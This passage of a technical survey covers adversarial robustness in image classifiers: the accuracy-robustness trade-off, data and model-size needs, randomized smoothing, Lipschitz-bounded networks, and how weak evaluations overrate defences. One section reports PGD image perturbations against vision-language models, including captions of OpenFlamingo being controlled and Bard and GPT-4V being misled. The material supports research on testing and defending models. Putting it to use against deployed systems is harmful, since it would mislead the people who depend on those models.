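No later model on the leaderboard provides a test of the prediction. Much recent work is about evaluation instead. For example, *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten leaderboard models under several norms, and the strongest of the ten dates from 2023.

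### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gives the best-known argument that training for robustness lowers accuracy. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and an input has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time. It also has 3,071 weak features, each equal to 0.054·y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.108 can change each weak feature's mean to −0.054·y, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

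Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this choice, however large the network or its training set. In the example, robust accuracy is at most 19 times the clean error rate, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. This is because an attacked input from class +1 looks exactly like an unaltered input from class −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong, and no classifier can be right about both. To reach high clean accuracy, a classifier must rely on the weak features whenever they disagree with the strong one, and the attacker controls the weak features.

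Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) objected in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that image collections don't look like this. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training pictures from different classes are about 0.21 apart in L-infinity, or 54 of the 255 brightness steps. Perturbing both pictures by 8/255 could close only 16 of those steps. A classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust on all these pictures, and Yang and colleagues blamed the trade-off on training methods that fail to find one.

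The objection is weaker than it looks, because data from the toy model would pass the same test. Among 60,000 random inputs, the closest two with different labels would typically be about 3.8 apart, while two shifts of 0.108 could close a gap of at most about 0.22. A limited number of points in thousands of dimensions are nearly always far apart. The finding shows that a robust classifier exists for the pictures in the collection, but not that one exists for all the pictures the collection represents.

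The opposite conclusion doesn't follow either, since nobody has shown that photographs resemble the toy model. Human vision suggests that any unavoidable loss of accuracy is small, at least when the perturbation limit is low enough to exclude invalid pictures. Such pictures may account for some of the loss at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that attacks during training also create invalid pictures, which would mean the network has to learn to label a picture "horse" when it no longer shows one.

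### The cost in practice

*VanillaBench* measured how much clean accuracy the leaderboard's 186 robust models had given up. The table gives its averages in percentage points.

| Collection and limit | Mean clean accuracy of robust models | Gap to ordinary training, same or similar architecture | Gap to best ordinary model | Ten most robust: gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 87.5% | −7.6 | −12.0 | −5.9 |
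| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.8% | −3.5 | −7.7 | −5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 66.6% | −17.5 | −29.5 | −21.2 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 73.1% | −8.5 | −17.9 | −13.1 |

Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary model overstates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the ordinary model may be far larger or have trained on far more data. Comparing by architecture is fairer but still rough, because *VanillaBench* had to use a related architecture for about half of the models. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points. But many robust CIFAR networks trained on extra or synthetic images that the ordinary networks did not have, so the loss with equal data may be larger than the measured gap.

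*A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) offers a cleaner comparison because it trained three sizes of the same transformer on ImageNet, both ordinarily and adversarially. Ordinary training gave clean accuracies of 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65%. The leaderboard lists clean accuracies of 72.34%, 74.04% and 73.76% for the adversarially trained versions, a loss of about 8 or 9 points each.

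Some of this loss is avoidable. MixedNUTS, another leaderboard entry, combines the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. On CIFAR-100 it has a clean accuracy of 83.08% and a robust accuracy of 41.80%, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the most robust single network in RobustBench's data. MixedNUTS thus gains nearly eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy, which would be impossible if the single network were already at a limit set by the data.

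### Why robust networks need more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a reason to expect robust models to need more training data. Suppose, for example, that each of an input's 3,072 values averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 4. The learner doesn't know these averages, so it flips the sign of every training example from the second class, averages all the examples and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

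Trained on a single example, this classifier is right on more than 99.9% of new inputs, but its accuracy falls to about 2% if an attacker can shift every input value by 0.5. Trained on ten examples, it is more than 99% accurate under the same attack.

The single example makes a poor set of weights because each weight is mostly noise. On an unaltered input, the effects of this noise largely cancel out, but an attacker can make them add up, as with any linear classifier. Averaging more examples reduces the noise that an attacker can exploit.

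Schmidt and colleagues proved that for data of this kind, at a suitable noise level, one example is enough for clean accuracy, but robust accuracy requires a number of examples that grows roughly as √d, where d is the dimension of the data, whatever the learning method. They also described data with values of only +1 or −1, for which simple thresholding removes the need for extra examples. That may help explain why networks became robust on the nearly black-and-white MNIST digits much sooner than on CIFAR-10.

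The leaderboard results support the idea that extra training images make models more robust. A WideResNet-70-16 from 2020 had a robust accuracy of 57.14% without extra images and 65.87% with them, and its clean accuracy rose from 85.29% to 91.10%. In 2023, a network with the same architecture and 50 million synthetic images reached a robust accuracy of 70.69%.

The synthetic pictures complicate the explanation. The leaderboard does not count them as extra data, on the grounds that their generators learned from CIFAR-10 itself. If so, the original 50,000 pictures already held enough information to train a more robust network, and adversarial training had failed to extract it. The generators may also contribute something, such as a built-in bias toward realistic variations.

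Training on more pictures also takes more computing. Each PGD step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with the usual ten steps, a training step takes nine times as much computing. Using only one PGD step would avoid most of this, but training can then collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained CIFAR-10 networks with plain FGSM at a limit of 12/255. The networks classified 80.23% of clean pictures correctly, but none under AutoAttack. With the best of the four one-step methods in that comparison, accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.13%.

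### Do robust networks have to be larger?

Mądry and colleagues expected robust networks to need more capacity, since a boundary that stays clear of a small box around every picture has to be more complicated than one that merely separates the pictures. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) turned this into a law in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. It concerns the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Suppose that a network with p weights fits n training examples in d dimensions so closely that it also fits some of the noise in their labels. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is then at least about

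√(n·d / p).

A network can fit n training examples of dimension d with only about n weights, but it needs about n·d weights to fit them smoothly, with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with n or d.

For CIFAR-10, n·d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. A network of 79 million weights would have a lower limit of √(154/79), or about 1.4, and one of 267 million could in principle be completely smooth. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images of 150,528 values each, so n·d is about 193 billion. A network of 200 million weights would have a lower limit of about 31, so the law suggests that robust ImageNet networks should be far larger than most of those on the leaderboard.

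These estimates are very rough, and the missing constants or a different choice of d could change them considerably. If d counts only the 216 directions that account for 95% of the variation in CIFAR-10, n·d falls to about 11 million, and many ordinary networks have more parameters than that. The proof also assumes that the inputs are spread out in a way that photographs may not be. And even if a network has a steep slope somewhere, that slope doesn't have to be close to a real picture.

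Under the law, size is necessary for smoothness but not sufficient. Networks with more than enough weights still have a robust accuracy of 0% after ordinary training. The scaling experiments also suggest that size isn't the main obstacle on CIFAR-10. According to Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, a network half the best size for a given compute budget needs only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss.

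### Other norms and larger changes

Adversarial training against one set of perturbations may give a network little robustness to others. For example, training with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 changes each pixel value by at most 8 brightness steps, so it never includes an image in which a single value changes by 100. That change has an L2 length of only 0.39, which is within the usual L2 limit of 0.5.

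Adversarial training may not help much against changes larger than those used in training either. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network withstands L-infinity changes of 0.3 well, but its accuracy drops sharply just above that. They also reported good resistance to large L2 changes, but Ford and colleagues explain this network as a set of thresholds, which can leave PGD without a usable gradient, so those L2 results may be too high.

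Ranking models by their results at a single limit can also be misleading. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured the distance from each picture to the nearest error they could find, which gives a model's accuracy at every limit. Two models' accuracy curves can cross, so one is more robust to small changes and the other to large ones. When they moved the limit away from RobustBench's standard value, nearly every model changed rank. On CIFAR-10, 17 models moved by at least five places under L2, and on ImageNet all ten moved by at least two under L-infinity.

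The giant ImageNet transformer kept 71.0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 70.4% under L2 attacks, but only 46.7% under L1 attacks. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so it favours large changes to a few values. Limits in different norms are not directly comparable, so the difference may partly reflect how strict the L1 limit was.

Adversarial training also helps with some everyday corruptions and hurts with others, notably fog. On RobustBench, one of the better CIFAR-10 networks trained against L-infinity attacks averages 82.82% accuracy over all corruptions, compared with 73.46% for the ordinary network. Networks trained specifically for corruptions do better than both, reaching up to 92.78%.

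### Large vision-language models

Model size and training data have not been enough to make ordinary image classifiers robust. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of such classifiers, found that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all those without adversarial training to below 10%. Vast and varied training data may therefore not be enough for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. Adversarial training at their scale would take an enormous amount of compute.

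*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* tested two open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, on 500 questions about photographs. The attacker used PGD to change the photographs but not the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| L-infinity limit | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 87.4% | 42.8% |
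| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

The figures don't support the study's conclusion that Llama 3.2 Vision is more robust in relative terms because its accuracy fell by less. Llama's accuracy without any attack was far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, which the study attributes mainly to how it set up the model. A model that already gets most questions wrong has fewer correct answers to lose. Llama also did better at 128/255 than at 8/255, even though the larger limit allows every change the smaller one does. A thorough search for damaging changes could not have produced that result, though the small sample may explain part of it.

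LLaVA's apparent robustness is doubtful for the same reason. At a perturbation size of 255/255, an attacker can replace the photograph with any other picture, including a plain grey one, yet LLaVA still answered about half of the questions correctly. It may have guessed many answers from the questions alone, since a question such as "Is the man wearing a hat?" has only two likely answers. A weak attack would also leave accuracy high. The study ran PGD for 5 to 30 steps and didn't use AutoAttack.

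The accuracies under attack are therefore upper limits, and probably loose ones. The study cites earlier experiments in which Schlarmann and Hein controlled the captions of OpenFlamingo, another open vision-language model, with changes of 1/255. Dong and colleagues attacked Google's Bard without access to its weights and made it describe pictures wrongly 22% of the time. The same pictures misled OpenAI's GPT-4V 45% of the time, so perturbations can transfer to large commercial models.

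## Which designs follow from the explanations, and have they worked?

Adversarial training works without an explanation of why the decision boundary lies so close to the images. Several other defences are each based on a proposed explanation, so each is a rough test of the explanation behind it. If a design removes a real cause, robustness should rise and stay high under strong attacks. The two designs that have held up best each come with a proof, and both protect only against small changes.

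### Voting over noisy copies

If rare errors in noise mean that the nearest error is far away, a builder can make errors in noise rare and convert the error rate into a guarantee. Randomized smoothing does this with any base classifier f. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a picture many times, runs f on every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change shorter than a certain L2 length, the certified radius, can alter the result of this vote. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, give it as

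(σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where p_A and p_B are the shares of noisy copies that f assigns to the two most common classes. Since p_B can't exceed 1 − p_A, the radius is at least

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the winning share and must be above one half. With σ = 0.5, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64 and a share of 99% gives 1.16.

This is the half-space formula with p in place of one minus the error rate. Suppose f misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, and an attacker wants to raise that share to one half with the shortest possible step. The attacker does best if the errors form a half-space and the step goes directly toward it. A step of length r then raises the share to Φ(r/σ − 2.33), which reaches one half at r = 2.33σ. Any other arrangement of errors requires a step at least as long, so the vote is guaranteed not to change within that distance. Ford and colleagues could only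 estimate the distance to an ordinary network's nearest error, because that network's errors need not form a half-space.

Voting alone therefore achieves little. If the base classifier's boundary were exactly flat, the vote's boundary would lie in the same place. In Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 example, the nearest error they found was 0.12 from the picture, and a vote at the same noise level would certify a radius of only about 0.11. Certifying a larger radius requires a base classifier that stays accurate in much heavier noise.

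Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy pictures. A later approach cleans up each noisy copy before f classifies it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model for this, an image generator that works by removing noise. Without retraining either the generator or the classifier, they reached a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, which was 14 points above the previous best. (Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right with a certified radius at least that large.)

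The diffusion model estimates the noise imperfectly, so the cleaned picture differs slightly from the original. Hedayatnia and colleagues searched for noise that made the cleaned picture especially hard to classify, and trained the classifier on those pictures. Certified accuracy on ImageNet reached 74% at a radius of 0.5 and 64% at 1.0, compared with 68% and 59% after training with random noise. They tested only 100 pictures, so each figure has a standard error of four or five percentage points.

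The choice of σ forces a compromise. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured it on CIFAR-10 with an existing diffusion model and classifier:

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% |

The zeros come from the sampling. Sun and colleagues classified 10,000 noisy copies of each picture and allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, one can conclude only that p is at least 99.93%, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ, or 0.8 at σ = 0.25.

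Their own method lets a second smoothed network choose the noise level for each picture. The guarantee holds as long as that choice stays the same throughout the certified region. On ImageNet, the method's certified accuracy was 60.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 48.0% at 1.0, well ahead of the earlier method they compared it with. But a fixed noise level of 0.5 did slightly better at every radius they list up to 1.5. The new method's advantage is at larger radii, since it still certifies 17.0% at 2.0, where the fixed level certifies nothing.

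Smoothing is also slow. On one graphics card, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 picture in the standard way and 23 seconds with their own method. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures, with up to 100,000 noisy copies each, takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

The certified radii are small by the standards of the L-infinity leaderboards. At a radius of 1.75, about the length of a change of 8/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 picture, Sun and colleagues' best certified accuracy was 8.8%, less than guessing would score. For a 224 × 224 photograph, an L2 radius of 1.0 covers a shift of only about two thirds of a brightness step in every value. The comparison is a little unfair to smoothing, because smoothing's guarantee also covers many changes that an L-infinity limit forbids, such as a large change to a single pixel.

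### Limiting the slope

A more direct way to keep the boundary at a distance is to limit how fast the scores can change as the input changes. Szegedy and colleagues had already calculated upper limits on how much each layer can stretch a perturbation. They multiplied these limits, found very large products, and offered this as a first explanation of the fragility. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes ten years of networks designed to keep the product small.

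If L is the Lipschitz constant of a network's scores (in the L2 norm) and M is the gap between the two highest scores, the label can't change within a distance of

M / (√2 · L).

The √2 is there because one score can rise while the other falls. In the two-pixel example, with scores 2·x1 + 3·x2 − 4 and −x1 − x2 + 6, the gap M at (4, 2) is 10 and L is 3.86. The certified distance is therefore 1.83, a little below the true distance of 2. Multiplying both scores by 100 also multiplies M and L by 100, so the certified distance stays the same.

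Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a gap of 10.2, but that gap falls to zero only about 0.07 away from the picture. A network with L = 1 makes a safer prediction, with a certified radius of about 0.24, even though that radius implies a gap of only about 0.34.

Nearly every standard network without attention layers has a Lipschitz constant, but the product of the layers' limits is usually far too high to be useful. Twenty layers that could each double a perturbation give a limit of about a million, even if no perturbation ever grows that much. Designers avoid this by building layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate their input without stretching it, so that the product is exactly 1. Some add a penalty that pulls the weights towards such matrices, but then the limit of 1 holds only approximately. Others compute the matrix from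 unrestricted numbers with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result, or change the optimiser so that every training step ends at an orthogonal matrix. The training loss also has to reward a large gap, or the certificates will be valid but close to zero.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used an optimiser of this last kind, which let them train networks with up to two billion weights. They also replaced convolution, which blends neighbouring pixels, with shifts of some channels by one position. They proved that, for a single channel whose edges wrap around, the only convolutions that preserve all distances are shifts, with or without a sign reversal.

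The table compares their certified accuracies with Hedayatnia and colleagues' results for smoothing. All radii are in L2.

| Collection | Lipschitz-bounded networks | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.6% at 0.28 | 69.6% at 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.8% at 0.42 | 62.8% at 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 41.2% at 0.14 | 74% at 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 22.4% at 1.00 | 64% at 1.00 |

At a radius of 0.14 (36/255), the CIFAR-10 network reached 81.7%. Smoothing isn't improving steadily at small radii. In 2019, SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial training to smoothing, had already reached 74.9% at 0.25 and 63.4% at 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

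Smoothing is far ahead on ImageNet, partly because it can use large existing models. A Lipschitz-bounded network needs only one pass per picture and its guarantee is deterministic, but it is much less accurate. The two ImageNet networks in the table classified 57.0% and 41.0% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 76.5% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Widening the network fourfold raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% in tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes. That fits Bubeck and Sellke's argument that smooth networks need many more weights, although it doesn't confirm their formula.

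Like the design that restricts the weights, smoothing limits the slope, but by averaging over noise. Brau and colleagues point out that applying Φ⁻¹ to the vote share for a class gives a function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the base classifier is.

Attention is one obstacle to better Lipschitz-bounded networks. An attention layer, the core of a transformer, multiplies parts of its input together, so its slope has no upper limit. Replacements exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Data are another obstacle. Brau and colleagues cite a finding by Prach and Lampert that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds only about 5% to certified accuracy.

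The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that a certifier that was proved correct and computed exactly still issued false certificates, because the network it was certifying rounded its calculations. Someone who controls the weights can produce false certificates for ordinary test pictures at standard limits. Murray's remedy is to calculate how far rounding could shift the scores and allow for it. A simpler mistake is to estimate a layer's stretch with a method that approaches the true value from below, because stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large.

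### Flattening the loss

The work on the boundary's shape suggests penalising curvature. A typical curvature regulariser compares the gradient of the loss at a picture x with the gradient a short step h away in a direction v, and adds

||∇L(x + h·v) − ∇L(x)||²

to the training loss, where L is now the loss and not a Lipschitz constant. This takes roughly one extra gradient per picture, so it is much cheaper than adversarial training, and the survey by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues rated it as about equally effective.

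That result supports the boundary-shape account less than it seems to, because the penalty flattens the loss around the picture, not the boundary. If the loss and its gradient are both small at the picture, and the gradient can't change much nearby, the loss stays low for some distance in every direction. The method therefore probably works by limiting the slope near each training picture. A Lipschitz bound limits the slope everywhere and provides a guarantee, which this method does not. A flat boundary can still be very close to a picture, as the striped pictures showed.

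### Why defences look stronger than they are

If a defence has no proof of robustness, the evidence for it is that attacks failed, but attacks can fail even when the decision boundary is close. The most common reason is gradient masking, where misclassified inputs are nearby but the gradient doesn't point towards them. Very large scores can cause this. So can random steps in a defence, which make the gradient differ from run to run, and operations such as sorting, which make the output depend on only a few internal values at a time.

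An adaptive evaluation changes the attack to suit the defence. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EoT). If one component blocks the gradient, the attacker can replace it with a smoother one, compute perturbations on the altered network, and try them on the original. AutoAttack does neither by default, so a high score under AutoAttack is weak evidence that an unusual defence is robust.

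In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence based on human vision, called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It gives the network several copies of a picture at different resolutions, each with added noise, and takes class scores from several of the network's layers. A rule called CrossMax adjusts the layers' scores to a common scale and uses the third-highest score for each class, so one or two fooled layers are not enough to determine the answer.

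The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defense was worth taking seriously because it needed no adversarial training, it did well against AutoAttack, and perturbations aimed at a class looked like that class. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained it with the released code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset within an L-infinity limit of 8/255. From the fourth row of the table onwards, each row adds to the attack in the row above.

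| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradient averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The biggest drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax. Perturbations computed without CrossMax worked much better against the full defence than perturbations computed on the full defence itself. If CrossMax had moved the boundary, the perturbations computed without it should have worked poorly.

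A simple check would have given reason to suspect this. Zhang and colleagues replaced the network's final layer with one trained so that every picture had a misclassified input nearby, then ran the original attack on it. An adequate attack should always find an error, but this one found one only 60% of the time.

Attacks can have faults too. Fort found that a bug in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation allowed perturbations ten times too large. The figures above are the corrected ones.

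This defence had perturbations that people can interpret but was not robust, and neither was an earlier defence called ME-Net. The episode also weakens a common argument for designs inspired by human vision, that interpretable perturbations are a sign of robustness because adversarially trained networks tend to have them.

Other designers have put a fixed model of the primary visual cortex in front of a network. Its filters respond to edges of particular sizes and orientations, and some versions add noise that imitates the variability of neurons. Zhang and colleagues count biologically inspired processing among the ideas that had already failed as defences. Designs based on human vision have worked poorly so far, perhaps because nobody knows which parts of it make people robust.

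### Moving pictures back to the manifold

If adversarial perturbations push pictures off the data manifold, a defence could move the pictures back before classifying them. Diffusion purification adds enough noise to a picture to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model trained on natural pictures. DiffPure, the best-known version, had a reported robust accuracy of 71.29% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, close to that of the best adversarially trained networks.

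Purification is random and uses many denoising steps, so its gradient is hard to compute correctly. According to *Auto-ART*, Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that earlier evaluations had used flawed gradients and too few random draws. When they corrected both, the robustness collapsed, even for versions that take a majority vote over several purified copies. A separate evaluation, DiffHammer, confirmed this.

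The same kind of denoiser works well inside randomized smoothing, where the test uses no gradients. This may be because the denoiser has an easier task there, since it only has to help the classifier label most randomly noised copies of a picture correctly. In purification, it must withstand the worst perturbation an attacker can find, and the attacker can target the denoiser as well as the classifier.

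The failure counts against a simple form of the manifold account, in which returning a picture to the manifold would restore its label. A denoiser can return the picture to the wrong part of the manifold. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the more noise was added to CIFAR-10 pictures before denoising, the further the results were from the originals, both in pixels and in a measure of how similar they look. But nobody has an exact projection onto the manifold of photographs, so the failure of one approximate method doesn't refute the account.

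### Oscillating units

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) introduced oscillatory predictive learning, a design that relies on how a network's units interact. Each unit is a point that keeps moving around a circle, and its neighbours pull it into step with them. If a perturbation disturbs a few units, the others should pull them back. The network first learns without labels by predicting one altered view of a picture from another, and then trains on labelled pictures in the ordinary way, without using adversarial examples at either stage.

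On CIFAR-10, it classified 86.8% of clean pictures correctly and 76.6% under attack at 8/255. Its accuracy under attack is higher than the best on RobustBench, but the attacks differ. Because the units start in random positions, Habibi and colleagues used AutoAttack's version for random defences, which runs two kinds of attack instead of the usual four. Here it averaged each gradient over 20 runs. They say their result is not directly comparable with the one on RobustBench.

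They also tried other attacks:

- PGD with five restarts, averaging over five runs, reduced accuracy from 79.8% with 10 steps to 76.1% with 100.
- Square Attack, which queries the network without using gradients, left 81.8%.
- Perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 left 70.6%.

An attack that uses the network's own gradients should do better than perturbations borrowed from a different network. In the last result it did worse, so the direct attacks must have missed many errors. A picture counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, so robust accuracy can't be above 70.6%. If the borrowed perturbations and AutoAttack had caused errors on entirely different pictures, it would be about 60%. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower it further.

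The ablations suggest that the oscillating units matter most. A model with these units but without the first stage of training kept 65.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, while an ordinary ResNet-50 that went through that stage kept 0.2%. The robustness also depends on how the units move. When each unit moved on a sphere in four dimensions instead of on a circle, clean accuracy rose to 92.1% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues conjecture that the extra dimensions let perturbations get around the pull of the neighbouring units. The same result would appear if both versions were fragile and only the circular one masked its gradients.

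This would be easy to check by computing perturbations on the four-dimensional version, where attacks evidently get a usable gradient, and trying them on the circular version. The two versions are much more alike than either is to a ResNet-50, and a similar substitution exposed CrossMax's weakness. Averaging over 100 runs instead of 20 would also help, since Zhang and colleagues saw gains up to about 100 runs.

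Some of the robustness is probably real. The network averaged 82.6% on CIFAR-10-C, including 82.9% under Gaussian noise and 77.6% in fog, and masked gradients can't inflate these figures because the benchmark doesn't involve an attack. The defences that Ford and colleagues exposed had not improved accuracy in noise. The leading adversarially trained network also took about 358 times as much computation to train. The result would be important even if robust accuracy were only 50% under a thorough adaptive attack, because ordinary training gives almost zero.

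### Suppressing non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues' account suggests removing non-robust features, but people building models have no list of these features. Several groups have added small modules that learn which of a network's internal channels to suppress or correct. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead rescale the channels in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. During training, their module, A3, also produces a version of the network's activity with the supposedly harmful signals amplified, as an example of what to avoid.

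All these modules are additions to adversarial training. The table gives Gonçalves and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 85.0% | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| With CAS (2021) | 82.5% | 50.0% | 43.4% |
| With CIFS (2021) | 80.6% | 51.3% | 43.7% |
| With FSR (2023) | 82.8% | 51.5% | 45.9% |
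| With FTA2C (2026) | 82.4% | 52.0% | 45.4% |
| With A3 (2026) | 84.4% | 58.7% | 47.3% |

A3 gained 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. The two oldest modules, which suppress channels outright, gained under PGD but lost under AutoAttack. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from making PGD less effective. A3's remaining 3.0-point gain may be real, though an attack adapted to A3 could reduce it.

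The modules are also a loose test of the account, because they learn to reduce whatever signals change under attack. That would make sense whether or not those signals predict the label on new pictures.

### Explanations without a usable design

Superposition has not led to a defence, mainly because nobody can directly control how much of it occurs in a real image network. Adding dimensions may not reduce it, because the network may use them to store more features, and a builder doesn't know how many it will store. Penalising overlap between features would require a reliable list of them, and sparse autoencoders produce only approximate lists.

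Training networks to change the dimension of their perceptual manifolds is difficult partly because measuring it takes so much computation. Salvatore and colleagues used up to a million sampled pictures to estimate the dimension for a single class, which is too many to repeat at every training step. A measure that needs less computation might make such training possible, but builders would first need to know whether to raise or lower the dimension, since the two studies of dimension and robustness have opposite results.

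Pal and colleagues' theorem still gives no practical way to find the robust classifier it describes, and the remedies for leftover starting weights have worked only in small experiments. Finer labels and second-order optimisation, which came out of the work on implicit bias, are easier to try, but no one has yet shown that the gains from either hold up against AutoAttack, let alone against an attack adapted to the method.
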